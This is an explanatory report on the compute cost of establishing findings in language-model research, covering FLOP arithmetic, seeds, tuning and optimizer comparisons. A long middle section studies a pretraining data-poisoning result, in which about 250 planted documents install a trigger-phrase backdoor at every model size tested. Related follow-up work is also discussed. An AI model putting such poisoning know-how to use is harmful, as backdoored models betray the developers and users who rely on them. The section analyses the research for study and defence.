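# Why simple findings in AI research take large amounts of compute to establish, and what follows for the field's knowledge

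## What a training experiment is and how its cost is counted

Machine learning is largely an experimental science. A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and no theory predicts in much detail how changing its design or training text will affect what it can do. Researchers find out by training models and measuring them. The calculation this takes is called compute. It runs on specialised chips that are expensive to buy or rent, so the cost of answering a question depends heavily on the number and size of the models researchers have to train.

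A finding that fits in one sentence can take hundreds of training runs to support. One well-known rule of thumb for spending a fixed amount of compute on a language model is to train it on about 20 tokens per parameter. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or fragments of words it is trained on. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained over 400 models to support this rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The models had between 70 million and over 16 billion parameters, and they trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. Whether so many models were needed depends on how much a single training experiment can show.

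### What happens in a run

A run is one training of one model from start to finish under fixed settings. At the start, the parameters hold random values. The training program feeds in a batch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program nudges each parameter in the direction that makes the actual next token more likely. The program repeats this with new batches, usually many thousands of times. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text in general. Fine-tuning is further, usually shorter, training of a pretrained model.

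Researchers have to settle nearly everything about a run before it starts. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how the company built a small open model called SmolLM3, prints the settings file for its test runs. The architecture, or layout of the calculation, has 16 layers, each 2,048 numbers wide, and about 1 billion parameters in all. The data is 70% educational web pages, 20% Python code and 10% mathematics. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, climbs to 0.0005 over the first 2,000 steps and then falls to a tenth of that over the next 18,000, with about 1.5 million tokens in each step. Settings like the learning rate, which people choose and training does not adjust, are called hyperparameters.

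The experimenter also picks a seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training text. Repeating the experiment with only the seed changed will give a slightly different result.

The length of training also belongs on the list, and it adds a good deal to the compute that research needs. Under the common schedule, in which the learning rate falls gradually along a cosine curve, the fall has to end roughly when the training does. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a schedule more than 25% too long left the model noticeably worse. So checking a 20-billion-token run halfway doesn't fairly show how a model trained on 10 billion tokens would have performed. That takes a second run from scratch. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) tests an alternative schedule that holds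 the learning rate constant and lowers it only in a short final phase. One long run can then branch into several finished models with different training lengths. In the paper's own experiments, this halved the compute.

### What researchers measure afterwards

The basic measurement is the loss, the model's average prediction error over a large body of text. A lower loss is better. If the next word in a text is "dog" and the model gave it a probability of 10%, the error on that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.10, or about 2.3. If the model gave it 50%, the error is about 0.7.

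Loss takes little compute to measure and is fairly steady, but it can mislead. Hugging Face points out that training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on general web pages because the next token is easier to guess, and the resulting model isn't necessarily more capable. Losses also can't be compared between runs that split text into tokens differently. So researchers also report benchmark scores, the share of questions a model gets right on a standard test of a subject such as school science or common sense.

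A loss of 2.5 is good or bad only relative to another loss, so researchers compare a new method with an existing one, called the baseline. Testing a new method therefore takes at least two runs. An ablation is a run that changes or removes one ingredient to measure its effect. Hugging Face's engineers change one thing per ablation, since otherwise an improvement could come from any of the changes. If a new component makes the model larger, they sometimes adjust the width or the number of layers to bring it back to about the same size, because a larger model may do better just by being larger.

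### Counting the operations

Researchers count compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The standard estimate for a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive the 6 as follows. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so this forward pass costs about 2N. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much. (For each layer the program does two multiplications of the same size as the forward one. One finds the changes to the layer's own parameters, and the other finds the error signal to hand back to the layer before.)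 The total is 2N + 4N = 6N per token.

The formula omits some of the calculation, chiefly the part that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. Using the expression in Kaplan and colleagues, that part would add about a sixth to the formula's total for a model as wide as Hugging Face's that reads 4,096 tokens at a time. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations piece by piece for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals ranged from 1% below the formula's to 10% above, which is close enough for budgeting.

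The estimate is less reliable for very small models, where even the definition of N is debatable. Kaplan and colleagues don't count the parameters that convert tokens into numbers or mark positions in the text. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), this excludes about 8% of the parameters in a 900-million-parameter model, but 94% in a 5-million-parameter model.

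Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 1e9 × 20e9 = 1.2e20 FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip common in recent studies, can do about 1e15 operations per second, going by the figures in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Real training programs reach only a fraction of that speed, called their utilisation. At 40% utilisation, one H100 does 1.44e18 FLOP in an hour, so the run takes about 83 GPU-hours, which is three and a half days on one chip or about ten hours on eight.

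The 40% is an assumption, and real figures fall on both sides of it. Hugging Face measured 42,000 tokens per second on each H100 for its 1-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 20 billion tokens take 132 GPU-hours, and the chip runs at roughly a quarter of its top speed. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a European Commission example in which 370,000 H100-hours correspond to 6.5e23 FLOP, or about 49% of top speed. A conversion from FLOP to GPU-hours can easily be off by a factor of two. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) assumes $2 per GPU-hour, and at that price the run costs between $130 and $270.

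### Why larger models cost so much more

A few hundred dollars isn't much for a scientific experiment, but experiments on larger models cost far more, because a larger model also needs more text. If D is 20 times N, the formula becomes C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N². Compute grows with the square of the model's size, so a model 10 times larger costs about 100 times as much to train.

The first three columns below follow Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates for compute-optimal runs, meaning runs whose model size and amount of data give the lowest loss for the compute spent. The last two columns are based on an H100 at 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, as assumed above.

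| Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | GPU-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 8 billion | 1.9e19 | 13 | $27 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2e20 | 83 | $170 |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 1.2e22 | 8,500 | $17,000 |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 5.8e23 | 400,000 | $800,000 |
| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 1.3e26 | 88 million | $180 million |

Because training compute grows with the square of the parameter count, the largest models in a study use nearly all of the compute. With one model each at 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, the largest uses 99% of the total.

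Many real models took more compute to train than the table suggests for their size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train far past 20 tokens per parameter when a model will serve many users, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Another of the Commission's examples in PPC Land's report is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, or nearly 900 tokens per parameter. Training it took 7.5e22 FLOP, more than 40 times the compute-optimal amount for its size.

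### From a first sign to an established claim

To get a first sign that an idea works, researchers train a baseline and a changed version and compare the results. To establish a general claim, they must show that the difference also holds with other seeds, settings, model sizes and data. This report is about the compute needed for that second step, which can be a hundred or more times what the first comparison used.

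The DeepMind study contains both kinds of evidence. In an appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues compare two models, each trained with 1e21 FLOP. One had 2.8 billion parameters, the size they recommended for that budget based on their own analysis. The other had 4.7 billion, roughly the size Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in earlier work. The smaller model performed better. Taken alone, this comparison would be a fairly persuasive first sign, but it shows only that one size did better than one other size at one budget. It can't show that 2.8 billion was the best choice, or what the best choice would be with a hundred times more compute.

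They needed the other 400 models for that. The paper does not give every detail of its runs, so outsiders have tried to estimate the total compute. Barnett puts it at 1.05e23 FLOP, while *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* arrives at 5.59e23 by assuming four training lengths for every model size. The two figures differ by a factor of about five, which shows how uncertain outside estimates can be. Even the lower one is about 50 times the compute used for the pair.

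Barnett also took 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly released language models, and estimated the total compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture that nearly every large language model now uses, took about 4e19 FLOP in total, a third of the compute for the 1-billion-parameter run worked out above. Barnett notes that these totals leave out failed attempts that were never published, and that validating an innovation at scale may often take much more compute than introducing it, with the work spread over several later papers. One innovation on his list that took more compute to validate is fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text. The first paper used about 6.6e22 FLOP, and DeepSeek's later validation used 8.6e22.

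Fitting a scaling law, a formula relating loss to model size, data or compute, takes many runs because a single enormous run produces only one finished model, which gives very little to fit a curve to. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* gives this reason for its more than 450 runs. *Skaling* (2026) fits its formula to 302 runs that total about 5e22 FLOP. The average run used about 1.7e20 FLOP, only some 40% more than the 1-billion-parameter example, so the total is large because of the number of runs. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (Jha, Onuţu and colleagues, 2026) observes that the fit needs only the best loss at each level of compute, so most of the runs in the usual grid help identify the best ones but are not used in the fit itself.

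A modest hypothetical plan shows how the two kinds of growth combine. Suppose someone wants to claim that a new training method beats the old one in general. They try both methods with every combination of five learning rates, three seeds and three datasets, which makes 90 runs at each model size. Doing this at 125 million, 250 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters takes 360 runs and about 10,000 GPU-hours, or $20,000 at the price above. Testing whether the method still helps at 10 billion parameters would take another 90 runs and 750,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.5 million.

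In practice researchers cut the plan down, especially at the largest model sizes. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher (280 billion parameters) and Chinchilla (70 billion), which they attributed to the cost of training.

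## A one-sentence result that took 72 trained models

Language models learn largely from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. Someone could plant documents there that make a model misbehave, which researchers call data poisoning. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. At every model size they tested, 250 documents were enough.

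### Why earlier experiments left the question open

A year earlier, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, for *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*. They assumed that an attacker controls a percentage of the training data, 0.1% in most of their runs. For one of the four behaviours they studied, they also tried smaller percentages, down to 0.0001%, and found a clear effect from 0.001% upwards.

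Every model in that study trained on 100 billion tokens, whatever its size, so a share of 0.1% always meant 100 million corrupted tokens and 0.001% always meant 1 million. Because the number and share of corrupted tokens changed together, comparing these runs could not separate their effects. Zhang and colleagues write that the cost of long runs limited how many settings they could try, and for the same reason they tested smaller shares with only their most effective attack. Larger models seemed more vulnerable to one of the four behaviours, but the other three showed no clear pattern, and the researchers left the role of model size open.

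The two possibilities differ greatly for large models. If an attacker needs to corrupt 0.001% of the training data, that means 2.6 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion, and 100 million for a model trained on 10 trillion. If only the number of corrupted tokens matters, the attacker needs no more for the larger model than for the smaller one.

### How the design grew to 72 models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, following the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. The training text grew from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest, but it included 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents whatever the model's size. At 250 documents, the corrupted text made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

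These 12 combinations can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of extra clean text, because the larger models always had more text. Extra clean text might weaken the attack, but larger models may also learn more from each example, which could cancel out that effect. To vary the amount of text alone, the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. This made 24 combinations, each trained with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

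The researchers' choice of behaviour reduced the compute they needed. A compromised model produces gibberish when a particular phrase appears in its input and otherwise works normally (a hidden behaviour of this kind is called a backdoor). Anthropic explains in its account of the study that researchers can measure this directly on a pretrained model, even partway through a run. Many other behaviours show up reliably only after fine-tuning, so testing one of those would have required a further training stage for every model and every intermediate measurement.

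To detect gibberish, the researchers measured perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. They compared the models' output on 300 test passages with and without the phrase, and counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 corrupted documents, the increase at the end of training was above 200 for every model size. In the charts in Anthropic's account, it was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 520 for the other three. With 500 documents, it was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes. With 100, the attack failed at every size. In the runs with half and double the data, the effect appeared after roughly the same number of corrupted documents.

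### What the 72 models cost

The compute figures in this table are arithmetic, using 6ND with the model sizes and token counts, and do not come from the paper.

| Parameters | Tokens per run | Runs | FLOP for all runs | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6, 12 or 24 billion | 27 | 1.4e21 | 0.5% |
| 2 billion | 20, 40 or 80 billion | 27 | 1.5e22 | 6% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 9 | 5.3e22 | 21% |
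| 13 billion | 260 billion | 9 | 1.8e23 | 72% |
| All sizes | | 72 | 2.5e23 | 100% |

On H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 per hour, training all 72 models would take about 175,000 GPU-hours and cost about $350,000. The nine largest runs would account for about $250,000 of that, and the 27 smallest for less than $2,000 in total.

Training the 72 models took about 80% as much compute as training OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 took 3.14e23 FLOP, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it. Many small models now take a similar amount. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on preparing multilingual training text, estimates 1.9e23 FLOP for SmolLM3, the Hugging Face model mentioned earlier. The poisoning result therefore took about a third more compute than training SmolLM3.

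The 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues used about a quarter as much compute as the 72 models, counted in the same way as the table. 6ND gives 6.1e22 FLOP for its 35 pretraining runs. Zhang and colleagues report a total of about 1.75e23 FLOP, which would be 70% of the later study's, but their figure probably counts everything the chips could have calculated in that time. They report a utilisation of 35%, and 6.1e22 divided by 0.35 is almost exactly 1.75e23.

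### The general sum

The same calculation works for almost any training study:

total compute = sum over model sizes of (6 × N × D × conditions × seeds × tuning trials)

If a study trains one model size on several amounts of data, each amount gets its own term. Conditions are the versions being compared, here the three document counts. Tuning trials are runs that test different hyperparameters to find ones that work well. Souly and colleagues had three conditions, three seeds and one tuning trial, so each combination of model size and data amount took nine runs.

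Trying five learning rates throughout would have required 360 models and 1.3e24 FLOP, four times the compute used for GPT-3. The researchers understandably left this out, but the learning rate can affect the result. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in a side experiment, cutting the rate to a sixteenth raised the number of corrupted examples needed more than fourfold. Pretraining may be less sensitive than this, but the figure of 250 probably depends to some extent on their training recipe.

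### What a cheaper study would have missed

The nine 13-billion-parameter runs used 72% of the study's compute. Without them, the study would have used about 7e22 FLOP, and the results would have looked much the same, because the curves for 7 and 13 billion parameters are very similar. But the researchers couldn't know this beforehand, and a claim that something stays constant with size is stronger when it has been tested over a wider range of sizes. Their models span a factor of 22 in size. Stopping at 7 billion parameters would have cut this to 12, with a largest model no bigger than the largest in the 2024 study. Still, that was a lot of compute to use on less than doubling the maximum size, given how similar the results were.

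Training the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, on 250 documents only would have taken three runs instead of nine and saved nearly half of the total compute. But it would have left out the 100-document runs, in which the attack failed. Those failures show that the largest model, like the smallest, needs more than 100 documents. If every run at the largest size had succeeded, the number required could have fallen steeply with model size without anyone noticing. Across all sizes, the 100-document runs took a third of the compute.

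A threshold between 100 and 250 documents is still fairly imprecise, but measurements made during training help narrow it. Going by Anthropic's charts, the effect set in after roughly 150 to 250 documents in the smallest model and 100 to 125 in the two largest. "Near-constant", as the paper's title puts it, is therefore about right, though the number may fall a little as models grow.

Using one seed instead of three would have saved two thirds of the compute. But with 250 documents the smallest model had a much weaker effect than the others, and a single run could not have shown whether its size or luck was responsible. Luck can matter a great deal in this kind of experiment. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a different behaviour and trained three seeds for their main settings. In one setting the success rate ranged from 24% to 84% across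 seeds. They had compute for only one seed at the smallest shares of corrupted data, and there the effect was slightly stronger with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which they attributed to noise.

Souly and colleagues could have used far less compute by skipping pretraining from scratch. They also ran much smaller tests on Pythia, an open family of models whose developers published saved copies from throughout training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter version at the halfway point and trained it for 300 more steps, with between 0.1% and 5% of the data corrupted. By 6ND, one such test takes about 2.6e19 FLOP, nearly 800 times less than a single 13-billion-parameter run. The corrupted examples were meant to make the model switch from English to German, and success again depended mainly on how many of them the model had seen. They found the same when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,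 an open model from Meta, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These smaller tests would have supported the first half of the finding, that the number matters more than the share, but not the second half, because each test used only one model size. The smallest share in the Pythia tests was also about 600 times the share in the 13-billion-parameter runs. And without the full runs, it would have been hard to know whether a few hundred steps on a half-trained model are a fair substitute for a whole pretraining run.

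Researchers can compare model sizes with less compute by fine-tuning finished models instead of training new ones. *PoisonForge* (2026) did this with 12 models between 2 and 32 billion parameters and found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability. Its largest model was more than twice the size of the largest in the 72-model study. However, the result is about corrupted fine-tuning data, and models from different developers differ in many ways besides size.

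### What remains unshown

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a short post about the study they co-wrote, Davies and Gal (2025) state that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model "regardless of model size or training data volume". The experiments support this up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. Developers now train even small models on far more text. *UberWeb* lists Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, at 36 trillion training tokens. As a share of that text, 250 documents would be about 140 times smaller than the smallest share in the study. The result may well hold there too, but a single training run at that scale takes 8.6e23 FLOP, more than three times the compute for all 72 models. Anthropic itself says it is unclear how far the trend continues.

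The figure of 250 doesn't hold for every behaviour either. Hu and colleagues tested whether corrupted pretraining data could make models that operate a computer take a harmful action. With 250 corrupted documents, they saw no effect at any of their three model sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, though they had only single runs and measured the effect after further training. With 0.1% of the data corrupted, they saw an effect that grew with model size.

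For some kinds of damage, the share of bad data may be the better measure. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse a model gets at predicting ordinary text as that share rises. They describe the damage as roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the share and C and a are fitted numbers that change during training and with model size. This needn't contradict the 72-model result. A model may need only a certain number of examples to learn one specific response, while its general quality depends on the whole mixture of text.

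It is also unclear how much of the effect would survive the further training that developers do before releasing a model. Souly and colleagues tested this only in their experiments that used less compute, where fine-tuning that imitated safety training almost completely removed the language switch from Pythia. Later findings on the role of model size conflict. The effect that Hu and colleagues found at a share of 0.1% survived further training and was strongest in their largest model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite for models that learned to favour one answer over another. After fine-tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

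The two studies differ in behaviour, model size and fine-tuning recipe, and any of these could explain the disagreement. To find out which, someone would have to vary all three in one study. Testing just three behaviours on Souly and colleagues' grid would take 216 pretraining runs and about 7.6e23 FLOP, not counting fine-tuning.

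## Separating a real improvement from chance and from uneven tuning

Souly and colleagues trained each combination with three seeds and didn't tune their hyperparameters. That was probably enough for an effect as large as theirs, but the gains expected from most new training methods are much smaller, such as half a percentage point on a benchmark or a 1% lower loss. A difference that small can easily come from luck, and it can also arise because researchers tuned the new method more than the baseline. They need repeated runs to rule out luck, and tuning runs for both methods to rule out uneven tuning.

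### How many runs a small gain needs

Suppose a method's benchmark score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of σ percentage points, and a new method is truly δ points better. Researchers train n models with each method and compare the averages. The difference between the averages varies by chance, with a standard deviation, called the standard error, of σ × √(2/n).

By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference where none exists, so the difference they observe has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a gain that is really there. For this, the true gain has to lie another 0.84 standard errors higher, at 2.8 in total. Setting δ = 2.8 × σ × √(2/n) and solving for n gives the number of runs per method:

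n ≈ 16 × σ² / δ²

If scores vary by half a point and the gain is half a point, each method needs 16 runs. A one-point gain needs only 4 runs each, but a quarter-point gain needs 64. (The real numbers are slightly higher for small n, because researchers usually have to estimate σ from the same few runs.)

At the prices used earlier, the 32 runs needed to detect a half-point gain cost about $5,400 with 1-billion-parameter models and $540,000 with 10-billion-parameter models. Most researchers run fewer. With three seeds per method, the smallest gain they can reliably detect is about 2.3 times the spread between seeds. With one seed per method, it is 4 times the spread, and they have to estimate the spread from other runs.

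### How much scores vary between seeds

Measuring the spread takes many runs that differ only in their seeds. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of the Pythia model at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the existing models, this made ten seeds per size. The 50 runs took about 1.2e22 FLOP by the 6ND estimate, as much as training one compute-optimal model with 10 billion parameters.

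At each model size, accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests changed in much the same way during training, whatever the seed. But two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters went wrong, with sudden jumps in the loss and sharp drops in performance. Ten runs are too few to estimate how often this happens. If the true rate were one in five, a comparison with one run per method would have a 36% chance of including at least one failed run, and if that run happened to be the baseline, the new method would seem much better than it is. The sample-size formula doesn't cover such cases, because it applies only when scores cluster around their average without extreme outliers.

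Spotting a failing run early would let researchers stop it and save compute. Van der Wal and colleagues could identify the two failures from statistics about the models' parameters, but a reliable prediction required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so stopping then would save little.

Models with similar average scores also gave quite different answers. When models differed only in their seeds, their agreement on individual questions was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A claim about how a model responds to particular questions may therefore need more seeds than a claim about its average accuracy.

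The researchers stopped at 410 million parameters because of the compute required. They mention an earlier set of ten 7-billion-parameter models, trained with different seeds on 210 billion tokens each. By the 6ND estimate, training that set to measure variation took about 8.8e22 FLOP, a third of the compute for the whole 72-model poisoning study.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to estimate the variation between training runs with less compute. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. They compared the variation between these runs with the variation between checkpoints (saved copies of the model) near the end of a single run. Benchmarks that varied more between runs generally also varied more between checkpoints, with an R² of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86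 for data order, where 1 would be a perfect match. Researchers can therefore tell from a single run which benchmarks are noisy. On ARC Challenge, a test of school science, the scores of a 1-billion-parameter model ranged over 1.7 percentage points within its last 30 checkpoints, so a half-point gain at the final checkpoint is very weak evidence of a real improvement.

Checkpoints can't replace repeated runs, though. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026) compares two optimizers, the rules that turn error signals into changes to the parameters. One had a lower loss at all 138 checkpoints and finished 0.021 lower. All the checkpoints come from one pair of runs, so a single lucky start could have affected every comparison. The paper warns that its data doesn't establish how much the result varies between seeds.

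### Reducing the noise in the measurement

Researchers can also use fewer runs if they choose a less noisy measure. Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar compute. They define its noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few checkpoints, and they divide both by the average score so that different benchmarks are comparable. They then replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure based on the probability a model assigns to the text of the correct answer.

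Scoring models by the probability they assign to right answers made a big difference on hard tests. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the ratio of signal to noise rose from 1.9 to 88.6. Small models can solve hardly any of these problems, but they still differ in the probability they assign to the right answers. For the average over all 30 benchmarks, the ratio rose from 10.0 to 31.5. Since the required number of runs depends on the square of σ/δ, this roughly threefold rise would cut the number of runs by about a factor of ten, provided the gain being tested shows up in the new measure as strongly as other differences between models do. The drawback is that a model can assign a higher probability to right answers without giving them more often.

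Adding more test questions is less dependable. On MMLU, a large test covering many school and university subjects, a subset of 16 subjects had a better ratio than the full test. Flawed questions may be part of the reason. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contained errors, half were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

Luck affects even a finished model's score. When a language model writes out a solution, it usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed for these random picks. Scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions worth 3.3 percentage points each, varied by up to 15 points between runs. Moving the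 same model to different computers changed its score by up to 8 points.

They then re-evaluated models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and its successful attempts are reinforced. Several of these models started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which averaged 28.7% on the 2024 AIME over ten attempts, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The developers of three descendants called Open-RS had reported gains of 10 to 15% on this and other tests. When re-evaluated, the three averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, and none was significantly better than the original. A fourth descendant, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0%, and its gains held up across several tests.

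With a spread of 5 points, by the formula, detecting a 3-point gain takes 44 attempts per model, while an 8-point gain takes only 6 or 7. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten attempts on small tests. Repeated testing takes far less compute than training, so there is little excuse for reporting a single attempt. However, their check covers only luck in testing. Retraining DeepScaleR with a new seed could still produce a better or worse model.

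Reinforcement learning was known for varying results between runs of the same algorithm long before researchers applied it to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' averages looked as if they came from different algorithms.

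### Why the baseline needs tuning too

Running more seeds doesn't fix a comparison in which one method is poorly tuned. The averages become more precise, but the difference between them still includes the effect of the tuning. Researchers usually know their own method best and want it to work, so they tend to tune the baseline less carefully.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned several language model designs with the same automatic search and found that an older design, when well tuned, beat its supposed successors. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, showed that the number of settings researchers try can determine which of two models scores higher. They proposed that papers report performance as a function of the tuning budget. A more radical solution is to treat tuning as part of the method.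 *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes a competition track in which an optimizer has to succeed on nine training tasks with a single set of hyperparameters.

Optimizers are a good example of how much tuning matters, because several teams have recently compared the same ones with great care and reached different conclusions. AdamW is the usual choice for language models. For each parameter, it keeps a running average of recent error signals and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Each parameter then moves by a similar amount whether its signals are strong or weak. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats a layer's parameters as a matrix, or grid of numbers. The changes computed from the error signals are usually large in a few directions and small in many others, and Muon rescales them so that all directions count about equally.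 SOAP and Shampoo are other matrix-based optimizers.

Papers introducing new optimizers have typically claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, meaning that AdamW needs that many times as much text to reach the same loss. This ratio is a form of compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute an old method needs to match a new one. A twofold speedup would halve the cost of pretraining, so it is a little surprising that few developers had switched by 2025.

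### Three careful comparisons

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, which they first released in September 2025, argue that many of the claims depended on weak baselines. Several papers had copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3. Changing just the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW itself up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. Using identical settings for both optimizers isn't fair either, because their best settings can differ greatly. Lion, another optimizer in the study, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. (Weight decay shrinks all parameters slightly at each step.)

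The researchers compared ten optimizers with AdamW in three phases:

1. For each optimizer, they varied one hyperparameter at a time and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They went through the list repeatedly until nothing helped. For AdamW the list had eight entries, including the learning rate, weight decay and batch size. They did this in six combinations of model size and training length, up to about 500 million parameters.
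2. They picked out the hyperparameters whose best values changed with model size or training length, and tuned only those in six more combinations.
3. They fitted formulas to the twelve sets of results and used them to predict good settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones were matrix-based, and their speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. In the longest runs at the largest size, Muon averaged 67.0% on ten benchmarks and AdamW averaged 67.2%, a difference too small to interpret without repeated runs. The researchers extended the trend to 7 billion parameters and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at that size.

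They also warn against comparing optimizers partway through a run, because two loss curves can cross, sometimes more than once, as the learning rate falls.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, did a similar study at about the same time. They trained 2,900 models, which took about 30,000 GPU-hours, or $60,000 at $2 per hour. The average run took only about 10 GPU-hours. Their largest models had 720 million parameters, and there the winners were AdEMAMix and MARS, two relatives of AdamW that Wen and colleagues did not find to be the fastest. (AdEMAMix wasn't among the optimizers they tested.)

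Semenov and colleagues found that settings inherited from popular training software can decide which optimizer ranks higher. An earlier paper had reported that SOAP beat AdamW. Its experiments used common defaults, lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its maximum by the end of training, applying very little weight decay and adding an extra term to the loss. Semenov and colleagues lowered the learning rate to a hundredth of its maximum, used more weight decay and left out the extra term. AdamW then beat SOAP in a setup chosen to resemble the original one.

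The third study, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, December 2025), partly responds to the other two. It reports that Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were all about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every model size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as long as the researchers adjusted the hyperparameters correctly for each size.

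### How muP adjusts the learning rate

The adjustment uses a method called maximal update parameterization, or muP, which predicts how the best learning rate changes as a model gets wider. Researchers can then tune a small model and calculate the settings for a large one.

In a layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, each output is a sum over all the inputs, with each input multiplied by its own parameter. muP starts from the requirement that one training step should change the outputs by about the same amount in a wide layer as in a narrow one. If the change grows with width, training eventually becomes unstable, and if it shrinks, the layer learns too slowly.

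Before training, a layer's parameters are random, so their contributions to an output partly cancel. The changes made by training line up with the input that caused them, so their contributions add up when the layer receives a related input. If each parameter moves by the same amount, an output with twice as many inputs changes twice as much.

AdamW moves every parameter by roughly the learning rate, η, at each step, so a layer's output changes by about η × d_in, where d_in is the layer's input width. To keep that change the same at every width, the learning rate has to be proportional to 1/d_in, so a layer three times as wide needs a third of the learning rate.

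Muon fixes the overall strength of the update matrix, so each entry is smaller in a larger matrix. By the same reasoning, the output changes by about η × √(d_in/d_out), so the learning rate has to be proportional to √(d_out/d_in). In most layers, the numbers of inputs and outputs grow by the same factor, so the ratio and the learning rate stay the same.

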